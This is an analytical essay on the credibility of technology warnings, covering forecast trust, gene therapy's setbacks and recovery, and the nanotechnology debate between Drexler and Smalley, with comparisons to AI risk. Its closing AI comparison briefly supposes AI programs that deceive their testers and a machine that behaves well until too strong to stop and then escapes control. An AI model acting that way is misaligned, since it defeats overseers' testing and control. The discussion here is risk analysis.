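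Other participants used an aid that recommended salting more often, 56 times in all, and was wrong on 38 of them (68%). According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, they trusted the forecasts less, were less likely to follow the advice and made worse decisions, though the effect was moderate. A very low rate of false alarms also led to worse decisions, because an aid that rarely recommends salt leaves roads untreated on many freezing nights. Lowering the false alarm rate slightly from its best level made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of freezing along with the advice improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow it.

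Bayes' rule suggests that a missed forecast should reduce trust more when the forecaster was more confident. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2030 also gives an 80% chance that it won't arrive by then. If it doesn't, listeners learn very little about that forecaster's reliability, but they should put much less trust in someone who said it was certain to arrive.

But confident forecasts get more attention online. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) reviewed published predictions of climate catastrophe and found that those that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller online presence. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists did. Rode and Fischbeck concluded that the media may prefer non-scientists because they sound certain, not because the media are hostile to science. They also suspect that climate scientists who try to appear unanimous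 make the danger seem graver and themselves less believable. The finding about online presence is a correlation, and famous people may hedge less and attract more readers anyway.

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) also found, across ten studies with 5,342 participants, that people hesitate to warn about unlikely disasters because they expect blame if nothing happens. In one study, Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5% chance of a virus that would kill millions. On a seven-point scale, their average willingness to warn the public was 4.56 under their own names and 5.25 anonymously. In another, 500 AI researchers expected more criticism for warning about an unlikely but severe harm from AI than about a likelier and milder one. These were imagined situations, and the differences were modest. People who had said from the start that a risk was unlikely attracted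 less blame when it failed to appear.

If cautious experts hold back and confident speakers reach more readers, the public will hear mainly from people whose forecasts are easiest to prove wrong. It will then judge the cautious experts by those forecasts too.

### The "crying wolf" objection to AI warnings

Critics often say that people who warn about AI are crying wolf. Some mean that people have always panicked about new technology. At the New York Times's DealBook Summit in 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said that people had thought everything from trains to electricity "the end of the world at some point". Others mean past warnings about AI itself. Kevin Roose, a journalist on the same panel, said that people were starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing new systems without the world ending.

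*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by a philosophy student, argues from track records. Every past prediction that the world would end by a certain date has failed, so anyone who makes a new one needs to show why it deserves more trust. The essay adds that AI researchers have repeatedly promised more than they delivered. But many of those promises came from people trying to build thinking machines, and the essay counts them against people who fear what such machines would do. The failed promises are good evidence that AI researchers misjudge dates, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous such machines would be.

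The record of failed doomsday forecasts is also less damning than it looks. Rode and Fischbeck write that apocalyptic forecasts are "observed only in their failure". Nobody would be left to record one that came true. If a technology had a 5% chance of ending human life, an accurate warning of that risk would still be followed by survival 95% of the time. Repeated survival can discredit people who were certain of a date, but it is little evidence against those who gave low odds.

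The usual reply to Guo's objection is that most earlier technologies drew no comparable warning from experts. Some Victorian doctors suggested in medical journals that the speed and shaking of trains could drive passengers mad, but they feared only for the passengers. New Yorkers of the 1880s feared electricity because overhead wires were killing people, and they wanted the companies to bury the wires. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists had already examined the idea and agreed that there was no danger. With AI, some of the field's most cited researchers are giving the warning.

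Experts warned about the millennium bug, a fault in computers that stored only the last two digits of the year. Programmers spent years repairing the software before 2000, so the quiet New Year was at least partly their achievement and is a poor example of a false alarm. Experts have also warned for decades that a nuclear war could destroy civilisation, and few people take the absence of such a war as proof that the warnings were foolish.

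This reply answers the careless comparisons, but it does not show that the warnings about AI are right. The railway doctors were experts too, and they were wrong. Researchers who know how to build AI programs may not be especially good at predicting what much more capable ones would do, and they disagree about it among themselves. The physicists at Geneva could check their answer against well-tested theory, but nobody has such a theory for superintelligence. Expert concern is a reason to examine the argument, but not enough reason to accept it.

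Roose's version needs a different answer, because a harmless chatbot is a missed forecast only for someone who predicted that this chatbot would be catastrophic. Most prominent warnings concern machines more capable than any yet released, and a call for strict rules on today's systems is not a prediction that they will cause a disaster. But people who never say when or how the danger would appear cannot gain trust, even though they cannot be proved wrong. In the ministry's accounts, a forecaster who makes no checkable prediction stays at 0.5.

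The student's essay suggests a way out of this by explaining why climate scientists deserve belief when they warn of catastrophe. It cites an assessment of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000. All 17 correctly projected warming, and ten matched the rate scientists later observed. The catastrophe had not happened, but the same reasoning had produced smaller predictions that anyone could check. People who warn about AI could likewise say in advance which lesser failures they expect first, such as programs that deceive their testers, and in what kind of system.

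## Gene therapy: losing trust and regaining it

Gene therapy treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells, usually inside an altered virus called a vector. Its developers made large promises in the early 1990s, lost much of their credibility around 2000 and later regained a good deal of it. Trials, deaths and approvals leave public records, so the causes of this loss and recovery are easier to trace than in most cases of hype.

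### Early promises and the 1995 review

In 1989 researchers at the US National Cancer Institute put a marker gene into immune cells and infused them into five patients with advanced skin cancer. The gene itself was not a treatment. The first attempt to treat a disease with gene therapy followed in 1990, in two girls whose immune systems had failed because they lacked a working copy of one gene (Edelstein, Abedi and colleagues, 2004, *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989–2004*).

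Expectations quickly exceeded what these experiments had shown. Forecasters expected gene therapy to treat single-gene diseases in less than a decade, according to *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches*, and Nik Brown recalls the hope that it would replace conventional drugs. *Expectations and beliefs in science communication*, a comparison of British, Danish and German writing from the period, found that over-optimism was stronger in some places than in others. The science alone therefore cannot explain the hype, as with the newspapers that Felt compared.

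By June 1995, 597 people had received transferred genes. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was spending about $200 million a year on the field, and companies were spending more. Strickland reports that the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, worried about what he called "hyperbolic claims by overly enthusiastic scientists" and about the journalists who listened to them. He appointed a panel led by two medical researchers, Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky, to review the research and advise on funding.

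Orkin and Motulsky (1995), in *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment*, concluded that none of the 106 approved trial protocols had definitively shown a benefit to patients. Every gene-delivery vector had shortcomings. Most of the studies could not have shown a benefit anyway, because they lacked proper controls, clear measures of success or exact counts of how many cells had taken up the gene. This made claims of success hard to prove or refute.

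The panel blamed researchers and their sponsors for "overselling", which had led the public to think gene therapy was far more advanced than it was. It feared that this would reduce confidence in the field and harm patients. People with cystic fibrosis might neglect their lung care while waiting for a cure, and couples at risk of having a child with a fatal disorder might count on a treatment that did not exist.

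The panel agreed unanimously that gene therapy's long-term potential was extraordinary, but said it could not predict when the benefits would come. It wanted trials in people to continue because animals are often a poor guide. It recommended more basic research on vectors, stricter trial design and more restraint in public statements, and it wanted gene therapy to compete for money with other medical research instead of receiving special funds.

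The journalist Kathryn Brown reported in *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report* that researchers in industry objected to the panel's tone. By mid-1999 Varmus thought that the field had responded well, with more basic research and more measured announcements. Even so, the number of new trials worldwide rose from 66 in 1995 to 113 in 1999. The increase shows that a public warning from respected scientists had not put off sponsors or volunteers, though researchers had not necessarily ignored the panel, which had asked for better trials, not fewer.

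### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a partial form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Diet and drugs generally kept it under control. In September 1999 he volunteered for a University of Pennsylvania trial of an adenovirus carrying a working copy of the gene. The researchers were looking for a safe dose and did not expect the participants to benefit. They gave small groups increasing doses, and Gelsinger was the eighteenth participant and the second to receive the largest dose. None of the others had suffered a life-threatening reaction. Gelsinger's immune system reacted severely to the virus, several of his organs failed, and he died four days after the infusion.

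Steinbrook, in *The Gelsinger Case*, sets out what investigators then learned about the trial:

- Gelsinger's liver was working below the minimum level for taking part on the day he received the virus.
- Earlier participants had shown liver damage serious enough that the researchers should have stopped and told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, at once.
- Monkeys had died after receiving the vector, and the researchers neither told the FDA promptly nor mentioned it to volunteers. The monkeys' dose was about fifteen times Gelsinger's, and at his dose monkeys had shown only minor effects.
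- The researchers had changed the protocol several times without notifying the FDA.

James Wilson, who sponsored the trial and directed the institute that ran it, had a financial interest in its success. He and his family owned 30% of Genovo, a company that gave the institute more than $4 million a year. Wilson denied that money had influenced any clinical decision.

The FDA closed all of the institute's trials in January 2000. In 2005 the university and a children's hospital in Washington together paid just over $1 million to settle government allegations of false statements. Wilson accepted a five-year ban on sponsoring trials, and none of the parties admitted wrongdoing, according to the Justice Department release reprinted in University of Pennsylvania Almanac as *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005).

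Several people had raised the main concerns years earlier. An NIH advisory committee approved the trial in 1995 by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions, though some members questioned giving the virus to people with mild disease and infusing it straight into the liver's blood supply. In the same year, a university committee examined Wilson's links to Genovo. The question of how the university could avoid liability if a patient died appeared in the committee's draft minutes but not in the final version.

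Officials acted on such concerns only after Gelsinger's death. When the NIH reminded researchers of their duty to report serious adverse events, it received 691 reports. California Healthline's *Gene Therapy* notes that the NIH had never seen 652 of them. The total shows how little the regulators had known, but not how many people gene therapy harmed, because many reports did not explain the cause of death and some participants had already been dying of cancer.

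Gelsinger's father Paul at first defended the researchers, but at a public meeting in December 1999 he learned that the treatment had never been shown to work in people. "I believed this was working based on my conversations" with one of the investigators, he later wrote. Orkin and Motulsky had warned of this kind of misunderstanding four years earlier.

### A cure that caused cancer

In 2000 a French team reported gene therapy's first clear success, in children with SCID-X1, an inherited disorder that leaves babies almost without an immune system. The team used a retrovirus, which inserts its genetic material into a cell's own DNA, so the correction lasts as the cells divide.

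By the end of 2002, two of the ten children had developed an illness resembling leukaemia. The virus had inserted itself near a gene that can drive cancer and switched it on. *Gene therapy of rare diseases as a milestone in medicine* reports that five of 20 patients who received this kind of treatment eventually developed leukaemia, and that a sixth case appeared about fifteen years later. In January 2003 the FDA halted American trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells. It eased the halt in April after its advisers discussed safeguards, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*.

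Researchers had known in theory that a retrovirus might insert itself at a dangerous place in the genome. From the French cases they learned which gene was involved, how the insertion caused cancer and roughly how often it happened, and they could use this to design safer vectors. The same trial was also the best evidence so far that gene therapy worked, so a regulator had to consider both the cancers and the cures to judge it accurately.

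### What the setbacks cost

The figures below up to 2003 come from Edelstein and colleagues. The later ones come from *Gene therapies development* (Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues, 2017), which uses the same database.

| Year | New trials worldwide | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2 | First attempt to treat a disease |
| 1995 | 66 | Orkin and Motulsky's report |
| 1999 | 113 | Gelsinger's death |
| 2003 | 53 | FDA halt after the leukaemia cases |
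| 2008 | 120 | First reports of improved sight in an inherited form of blindness |
| 2015 | 163 | Three years after the first European approval |

On these figures, new trials fell by 53% between 1999 and 2003. Later versions of the database, which include trials reported late, list 116 for 1999 and 81 for 2003, a fall of 30%. The United States took longer to recover than the world as a whole. *Clinical Development of Gene Therapies* (Lapteva, Purohit-Sheth and colleagues, 2020), a review by FDA staff, reports that American applications to begin testing in people reached their lowest point in 2002 and stayed roughly level from 2003 to 2012.

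Lost trust was only one of the field's problems. Of the American programmes that began between 1988 and 1998, 97% eventually stopped, after an average of 8.6 years. Some stopped because they caused harm, others because they did not work or no longer made business sense. Wilson later told Scientific American that the field's fall was inevitable and the death had only triggered it. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Orkin and Motulsky's findings support him.

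Investors had put much of their money into early-stage vectors. When a Seattle company agreed to buy Genovo in August 2000, Wilson's share of the payment was stock worth about $13.5 million. The stock then lost much of its value, though biotechnology shares were also falling generally.

Not all governments retreated from gene therapy. In 2003 the British government promised £10 million over three years to revive the field and suggested that the first licences might come within five to ten years. Critics called the plan too optimistic. That year Brown described gene therapy as moving through cycles of legitimacy and thought it had found only niche uses. The first European approval came in 2012, within the government's range, which shows that people can misjudge a technology when it is out of favour as well as when it is fashionable.

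### How trust returned

Researchers first improved the vectors. They moved from the retroviruses that had caused leukaemia to redesigned ones, and began to test where a vector inserted itself. Adenoviruses like the one that killed Gelsinger fell from 28% of new American products in 1998 to 6% in 2019.

Regulators tightened supervision at the same time. From 2000 the FDA required every sponsor to report each year on manufacturing, animal safety and the conduct of trials. It also increased inspections and in 2006 issued guidance on monitoring patients for delayed harm. An NIH working group wrote in *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects* (2000) that only "a fair and open system in which all parties are held accountable" could restore public confidence.

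Developers also aimed at narrower targets, such as a single faulty gene in the eye, where a small dose is enough. Luxturna, for example, treats one rare form of inherited blindness. Its developers tested it by asking patients to walk an obstacle course in progressively dimmer light, so people could understand the result without trusting the developers' enthusiasm. After a year, 13 of 20 treated patients could complete the course at the lowest light level, and none of the untreated comparison group could.

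The FDA approved Luxturna in December 2017. PLOS Blogs' *Gene Therapy Update* (2019) describes this as the first American approval of a gene therapy, but Clinical Trials Arena names Kymriah, a leukaemia treatment that the FDA had approved a few months earlier. Hanna and colleagues count an even earlier product, a modified virus for skin cancer.

Approval did not persuade everyone. Glybera, the first product approved in Europe, cost about €1.1 million per patient. The French health authority found its benefit insufficient, German officials could not quantify it, and the manufacturer let the licence lapse in 2017. Hanna and colleagues still suggest, based on a later rise in trial numbers, that Glybera's approval in 2012 encouraged investors. That is possible, but better vectors and good early results could have led to both the approval and the new trials. American applications doubled between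 2012 and 2015, before Luxturna or Kymriah reached the market.

Regulators' actions are firmer evidence of restored trust. According to The Scientist's *Report Ease Gene Therapy Reviews*, a panel of the US Institute of Medicine concluded in 2013 that gene transfer was no longer necessarily the technology most in need of special oversight. The NIH stopped separately reviewing gene therapy trials in 2018, and in 2020 the FDA replaced its 2006 guidance with less burdensome rules.

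### New medicines, deaths and withdrawals

In November 2023 Britain approved Casgevy, the first medicine based on CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. The FDA approved it in December. Casgevy treats sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain. Of the 31 patients researchers had followed for long enough, 29 went at least a year without a severe attack. By the end of 2024 regulators around the world had approved 55 gene therapy products, according to *The Era of Gene Therapy*.

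In May 2025, doctors in Philadelphia, where Gelsinger died, reported that they had treated a baby with a CRISPR-based medicine made for him alone. The baby's disorder, like Gelsinger's, caused ammonia to build up in the blood. The doctors delivered the medicine in fatty particles instead of a virus. The baby improved, but one case is not enough to tell how often the method would work.

The same year, two teenage boys died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy made by the American company Sarepta. A man in a Sarepta trial for another muscle disease also died. In July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused at first but agreed three days later. The FDA soon allowed shipments to resume for patients who could still walk, and in November it restricted the treatment to them and added its strongest warning.

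The evidence for Elevidys had been disputed before anyone died. Its largest trial had missed its main goal, and a senior FDA official had overruled the agency's reviewers to widen its use. Approval is therefore an imperfect sign that outsiders have checked a result. But in 2025 the FDA restricted Sarepta's products and left most of the field alone, which suggests that regulators could now distinguish one treatment's dangers from another's.

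Several companies have found that a gene therapy can work and still not sell. Pfizer withdrew its haemophilia treatment Beqvez in February 2025, less than a year after its American approval, because few patients or doctors wanted it. Bluebird bio, which had three approved gene therapies and was once worth around $10 billion, sold itself to private investors that year for less than $100 million.

### How far the comparison with AI risk holds

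The developers of gene therapy could regain trust after their broken promises by producing a treatment that worked. People who warn of an AI catastrophe can offer only smaller successes, as climate modellers did with their early projections.

A medical trial also limits the harm, because researchers can begin with low doses, treat a few volunteers and stop when something goes wrong. Even so, researchers could not predict the eighteenth patient's reaction from those of the first 17. Companies can also release AI systems in stages, which should expose faults that grow gradually with a system's abilities. Staged release would work much less well against the danger Bostrom describes, a machine that behaves well until it is too strong to stop. If such a machine escaped control, the harm would extend beyond people who had agreed to take the risk.

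That difference matters only if Bostrom is right about how such machines would fail. If dangerous behaviour appears early and in mild forms, gene therapy is a useful model, and some of the AI incidents of 2026 may be comparable to its adverse events. If it first appears late or in a severe form, waiting for an identifiable victim before acting on a warning could be disastrous.

Orkin and Motulsky had most of the qualities an audience could want in someone giving a warning. They knew the science, accepted the technology's promise, named no dates and listed specific faults. Their advice still did not prevent the failures in Gelsinger's trial, so credible experts may not be enough to change what researchers do. After Gelsinger died, the NIH could at least demand the missing reports quickly, because the law already required researchers to file them.

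## Nanotechnology: warnings rejected along with promises

Unlike the promoters and critics of gene therapy, those of nanotechnology disagreed about what the name meant. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, about the width of ten hydrogen atoms. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" for machines that would build objects atom by atom. By the early 2000s governments were spending billions of dollars under that name on research that had little to do with such machines. Many scientists rejected Drexler's predictions of both abundance and disaster because they did not believe the machines could be built. Superhuman AI first appeared in American law during this dispute.

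### Assemblers and grey goo

As a student at MIT, Drexler worked for Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who designed space colonies. In *California Dreamin'*, the historian Patrick McCray calls both men "visioneers", people who imagine a transformed society and do the engineering calculations to support the idea. In 1981 Drexler argued in a scientific journal that engineers who learned to design protein molecules could use them to build tiny machines. Those machines, he wrote, could then build better ones, and eventually products in which every atom was placed by design.

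Drexler's popular 1986 book *Engines of Creation* describes the machines as assemblers. An assembler would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where its program specified. Drexler called this process molecular manufacturing and expected it to make goods cheaply and cleanly, and perhaps to repair living cells.

Assemblers would also have to copy themselves, because one working alone would be far too slow. The chemist Richard Smalley, who became Drexler's best-known critic, later calculated that a machine placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to assemble 12 grams of carbon, which contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms. But if the machine itself contained a billion atoms, he noted, it could copy itself in a second, and if every copy did the same, there would be about 10¹⁸ machines after a minute. Together they could assemble the 12 grams in less than a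 thousandth of a second.

Drexler's warning uses the same arithmetic. He imagined a machine in a vat of chemicals that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion machines. They would outweigh the Earth within two days if the chemicals lasted, but the chemicals would run out long before then. Machines that could feed on ordinary matter might keep multiplying for longer. They could crowd out plants and bacteria and turn the living world into what Drexler called "grey goo".

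Both the promise of cheap goods and the warning about grey goo depended on self-copying assemblers, so a chemist who thought such assemblers impossible could dismiss both. The AI risk argument is vulnerable to the same kind of dismissal, since an AI that isn't capable enough to cure every disease probably isn't capable enough to overpower humanity either.

The Joint Economic Committee's *Nanotechnology* (2007), a study for the US Congress, reported that most scientists had discredited grey goo. It said that nobody knew how to make the self-replicating machines and that it was unclear where they would get their energy. The first point was true but was weak evidence about the future. The second is weaker than it sounds, because bacteria find energy almost everywhere. Drexler himself revised the warning in 2004, arguing that molecular manufacturing would not need free-living replicators because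 fixed machines in a factory could do the work. Someone would then have to build a runaway replicator deliberately, and he came to regard grey goo as the wrong danger to concentrate on.

### Bill Joy's essay

Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000, brought the idea of grey goo to a much larger audience. Kurzweil's hopeful predictions of intelligent machines had alarmed Joy. The Joint Economic Committee lists three fears in the essay: that tiny machines might multiply out of control, that people might use new knowledge of biology to create diseases, and that AI might produce an intelligence superior to ours that did not act in our interest.

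Joy thought these technologies differed from nuclear weapons in two ways. A virus or a replicator can make more of itself, and a small group with the right knowledge might create a disease without the rare materials and large factories that a nuclear weapon requires. He proposed "relinquishment", an agreement to give up the most dangerous research.

As a successful computer engineer, Joy was harder to dismiss than most futurists. But he took his predictions largely from Drexler and Kurzweil, so his warning was no more reliable than their forecasts. He published it three months after President Clinton had announced a large national programme of nanotechnology research, so people who wanted Congress to fund the programme had to explain why it would not destroy the world.

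### The argument with Smalley

Smalley was well placed to give that explanation. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules, and had campaigned for the national programme. He also credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in nanotechnology. In September 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers could never work.

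When two molecules react, Smalley wrote, perhaps five to fifteen atoms near the point of contact move in a coordinated way. To control the reaction, an assembler would need to control all of them, with a separate manipulator for each. He had two objections to this:

- *Fat fingers.* The manipulators would themselves consist of atoms, and there is not enough room for so many of them in a space about a nanometre across.
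- *Sticky fingers.* An atom would often bond to the manipulator that was carrying it, and the manipulator could not let go.

Drexler replied in an April 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules so that they reacted through ordinary chemistry. Living cells contain something similar, the ribosome, which builds proteins by joining smaller molecules in the order that the cell's genes specify.

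*Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed the letter that December with the three that followed it. In the first reply, Smalley agreed that fingers would not work. He wrote that enzymes and ribosomes in living cells guide reactions precisely but need water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel, silicon chips or most other things Drexler had promised. Drexler answered that the ribosome was only an example, and that his assemblers would work without water, using rigid mechanical parts to position the molecules. Smalley responded that pressing two molecules together does not make them react as the designer wishes. He argued that a tool would have to guide the atoms throughout the reaction, and that Drexler had not shown what that tool would be. He accused Drexler of living in a "pretend world" where a computer program controlled the atoms.

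Drexler and Smalley had each found a real weakness in the other's case. The manipulator "fingers" Smalley argued against were not part of Drexler's design, and not every enzyme needs water around it. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review by an expert committee, notes that the proteins that produce oxygen in photosynthesis work outside a watery environment. Drexler had calculations but no working device. *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book, is much more detailed than *Engines of Creation*, but its designs require tools that nobody has built.

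The National Research Council came closest to a neutral verdict. Researchers had already used the fine tip of a microscope to remove single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, and then placed single phosphorus atoms in the gaps. The council's committee concluded that nothing in physics ruled out patterning materials at the scale of atoms, and that Drexler's arguments used accepted science. But it thought nobody could yet predict how fast or how accurately his manufacturing systems would work, or how much energy they would waste. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, which was also far ahead of what engineers could build. It recommended funding experiments to test such ideas, rather than accepting or dismissing them.

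Few readers of the exchange would have reached a verdict like that. Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin argue in *Bounding an emerging technology* (2011) that the magazine's staff helped reduce many separate uncertainties to a contest between two men. Smalley's last letter also went beyond chemistry. He accused Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children", and assured readers that there would be no self-replicating mechanical nanobot. That reassurance followed if he was right about the chemistry, but his argument applied only to machines of Drexler's kind. It had no bearing on engineered diseases or AI, the other two dangers in Joy's essay.

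### How the national programme kept the word

In January 2000, Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research across federal agencies. Congress gave it a legal basis in 2003, and some accounts mistake that year for its beginning. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, the programme received about $20.9 billion between fiscal years 2001 and 2015.

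Its planners defined nanotechnology by size, as the understanding and control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres. This definition covers transparent sunscreen, stain-resistant cloth and computer chips, and gives assemblers no special place. McCray writes that the planners largely ignored Drexler's contributions, both as a thinker and as the person who popularized the subject. Cynthia Selin (2007), in *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology*, treats the dispute as partly about time. Drexler's nanotechnology lay decades ahead, and researchers who needed results sooner used the word for nearer-term work.

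The planners left out the promises associated with grey goo but kept other large ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, advocates of the programme were still promising in 2015 that it could lead to replacement organs, cheap clean power and a sugar-cube-sized memory device able to hold the entire Library of Congress. David Berube's book *Nano-Hype* (2006) finds exaggeration among officials and businesses as well as futurists.

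Sociologists call this boundary work, meaning scientists' efforts to mark some people and claims as outside their science. It can protect a field from both nonsense and bad publicity, and outsiders often cannot tell which purpose it serves. Vicki Colvin, who directed a nanotechnology centre at Smalley's university, told Congress in 2003 that a "public relations nightmare" could devastate research. Drexler argued the following year that fear of grey goo had led the programme's leaders to deny that assemblers were possible. They had a motive to deny it, but they may still have been right about the chemistry.

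Warnings about nanoparticles had a better reception. In 2004 two research teams separately reported the effects of putting carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, into the lungs of mice and rats. Both teams compared the nanotubes with more familiar dusts and found that the nanotubes were toxic in ways that ordinary carbon black was not. The National Research Council thought there was too little evidence to say how great the risk to people was, and recommended more research and some precautions in the meantime. For 2006 the National Nanotechnology Initiative set aside $38.5 million, or 3.7% of its budget, for research on health and environmental risks, and another 4% for ethical, legal and social questions.

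So the programme's leaders were willing to fund research that might show nanotechnology to be harmful. Toxicologists had a material to test, animals to test it on and other dusts for comparison. Regulators could try to apply existing chemical laws. Nobody who warned about grey goo or superhuman AI could offer any of these.

### The comparison with cryonics

Drexler's supporters had both money and attention. In 1986 he and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in California to promote nanotechnology and prepare for its effects. McCray describes gifts from software entrepreneurs and from ordinary programmers who had made money when their companies sold shares. Peterson explained that computer people were used to controlling bits exactly and loved the idea of doing the same with atoms.

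Programmers knew enough about technology to find molecular assemblers plausible but, unlike chemists, had never had to make a difficult reaction work. This resembles the "certainty trough", in which people somewhat removed from research are more confident in it than the researchers are.

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser asked why molecular manufacturing had attracted so little scientific interest. Muehlhauser, who had previously run MIRI, chose his cases partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk research. He compared molecular manufacturing with cryonics, which preserves dead people at very low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Cryonics companies had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s.

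Muehlhauser noticed the same sequence in nanotechnology and cryonics. Advocates sought publicity before they had done much technical work, and they wrote dismissively about the closest established science, which was chemistry for Drexler and cryobiology (the study of living things at low temperatures) for cryonics. Scientists in those established fields resented the attention the advocates received, and some wrongly suspected that large grants had come with it. The scientists then worked to keep the newcomers out.

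By one account, the cryobiologists called cryonics advocates frauds until the advocates threatened to sue. They also changed their society's rules to refuse the advocates membership, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and urged California's regulator of funeral directors to investigate. Muehlhauser points out that this account comes from a supporter of cryonics.

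Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether any of this changed the outcome. Both fields depend on claims that may be false, and that alone could explain why scientists stayed away. His comparison cannot separate the two explanations, because he picked two fields that failed and looked for what they shared. Successful fields may have irritated scientists in neighbouring fields just as much. In the same study, he also lists popular media among the methods that often work for a new movement.

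The timing does not fully fit either. Drexler published a technical paper five years before his popular book, and *Nanosystems* came out long before the argument with Smalley. If the main problem had been publicity before technical work, the technical work should have helped more. Perhaps it came too late to change anyone's mind, but it is at least as likely that chemists wanted an experiment.

The comparison gives people who warn about AI a reason to be polite to AI researchers and to do technical work early. Neither has much downside, so the advice is sound even if Muehlhauser's doubts are justified.

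### Superhuman AI in an Act of Congress

Congress was more open to futurists than the chemists were. On 9 April 2003 the House Science Committee held a hearing on a bill to give the nanotechnology programme a basis in law. Two of the four witnesses were the futurists Kurzweil and Peterson. The others were Colvin and Langdon Winner, a political scientist who wanted citizen panels to help decide the technology's future.

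In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) told the committee that by the 2020s nanotechnology would make almost any product for pennies per pound and offer the chance to overcome poverty, disease and ageing. He added in writing that machine intelligence would far exceed human intelligence well before 2050. He also said, incorrectly, that experts now agreed that molecular-scale assembly was feasible. Smalley had denied in print 18 months earlier that it was feasible, and three years after the testimony the National Research Council found that most researchers in the field thought it too early to judge.

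Kurzweil accepted that self-replicating machines could threaten the planet, but he rejected Joy's remedy. He argued that nanotechnology was advancing in hundreds of places at once, so only a totalitarian state could stop it, and that a ban would drive the work underground. He expected defences to improve along with the dangers, as antivirus software had. This is a reasonable objection to a broad ban, but it is less reassuring about the danger itself. People built their defences against computer viruses by surviving many attacks, and they might not survive a first serious failure of the kind Joy feared.

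Brad Sherman, a California Democrat on the committee, asked the witnesses how long it would be before AI surpassed human intelligence. Their answers ranged from 25 to 45 years, or 2028 to 2048, according to *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), a short summary of the session. Winner hoped it would never happen. Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, asked whether nanotechnologists were trying to create a successor species. Kurzweil said the goal was to improve human abilities, and Colvin called stories about self-replicating machines untenable. Peterson, whose institute had done much to publicise the long-term dangers, warned that fear of them was "spilling over" onto harmless present-day research.

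The committee returned to the subject when it amended the bill a few weeks later. *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) recounts that members debated grey goo and Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, in which swarms of tiny robots hunt living creatures. Sherman and Bell wanted 5% of the research money set aside for studies of nanotechnology's effects on society. Sherman also won an amendment adding "nonhuman intelligence" to the subjects of those studies, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House*. The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19.

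President Bush signed the final version on 3 December 2003, two days after the date on the magazine issue that carried the argument between Drexler and Smalley. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. It also contained two provisions on AI:

- The programme had to ensure that people considered certain societal concerns while they developed nanotechnology. Among these was its possible use in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".
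- The National Research Council had to carry out a study of responsible development, and to consider whether nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies. The list of subjects included self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI.

Futurists helped bring superhuman AI to the attention of Congress, which wrote it into law as a concern more than ten years before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. But the law dealt with AI only as something that nanotechnology might help create, so the question went to nanotechnology experts.

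### What the National Research Council did with the order

The National Research Council appointed a committee of 23 people. Their report, published in 2006, mentions their expertise in materials, medicine, business, defence, safety and ethics, but not in AI. In the preface, the committee declined to assess nanotechnology's more futuristic aspects, such as its use in developing AI "and similar topics popularized in science fiction", calling such an assessment "premature and speculative at best". The committee chose to address "potential real risks rather than perceived risks", so its chapter on responsible development covers toxic particles, workers' safety, regulation and public involvement.

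The committee had a defensible reason. It had decided to examine only subjects with some reliable data, and in 2006 there were none on superhuman AI. Any standards for such a machine would have been guesswork. The committee also included Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil two years later, so the decision was not simply the work of people hostile to futurists.

The choice of words is harder to defend. A lack of data is a reason to call a risk unknown, but by contrasting "perceived" risks with "real" ones, the committee implied that the risks it had declined to study were not real. It could have recommended that computer scientists study them, or that a later review return to them. It treated Drexler's manufacturing proposals much more carefully, setting out what nobody knew and suggesting experiments.

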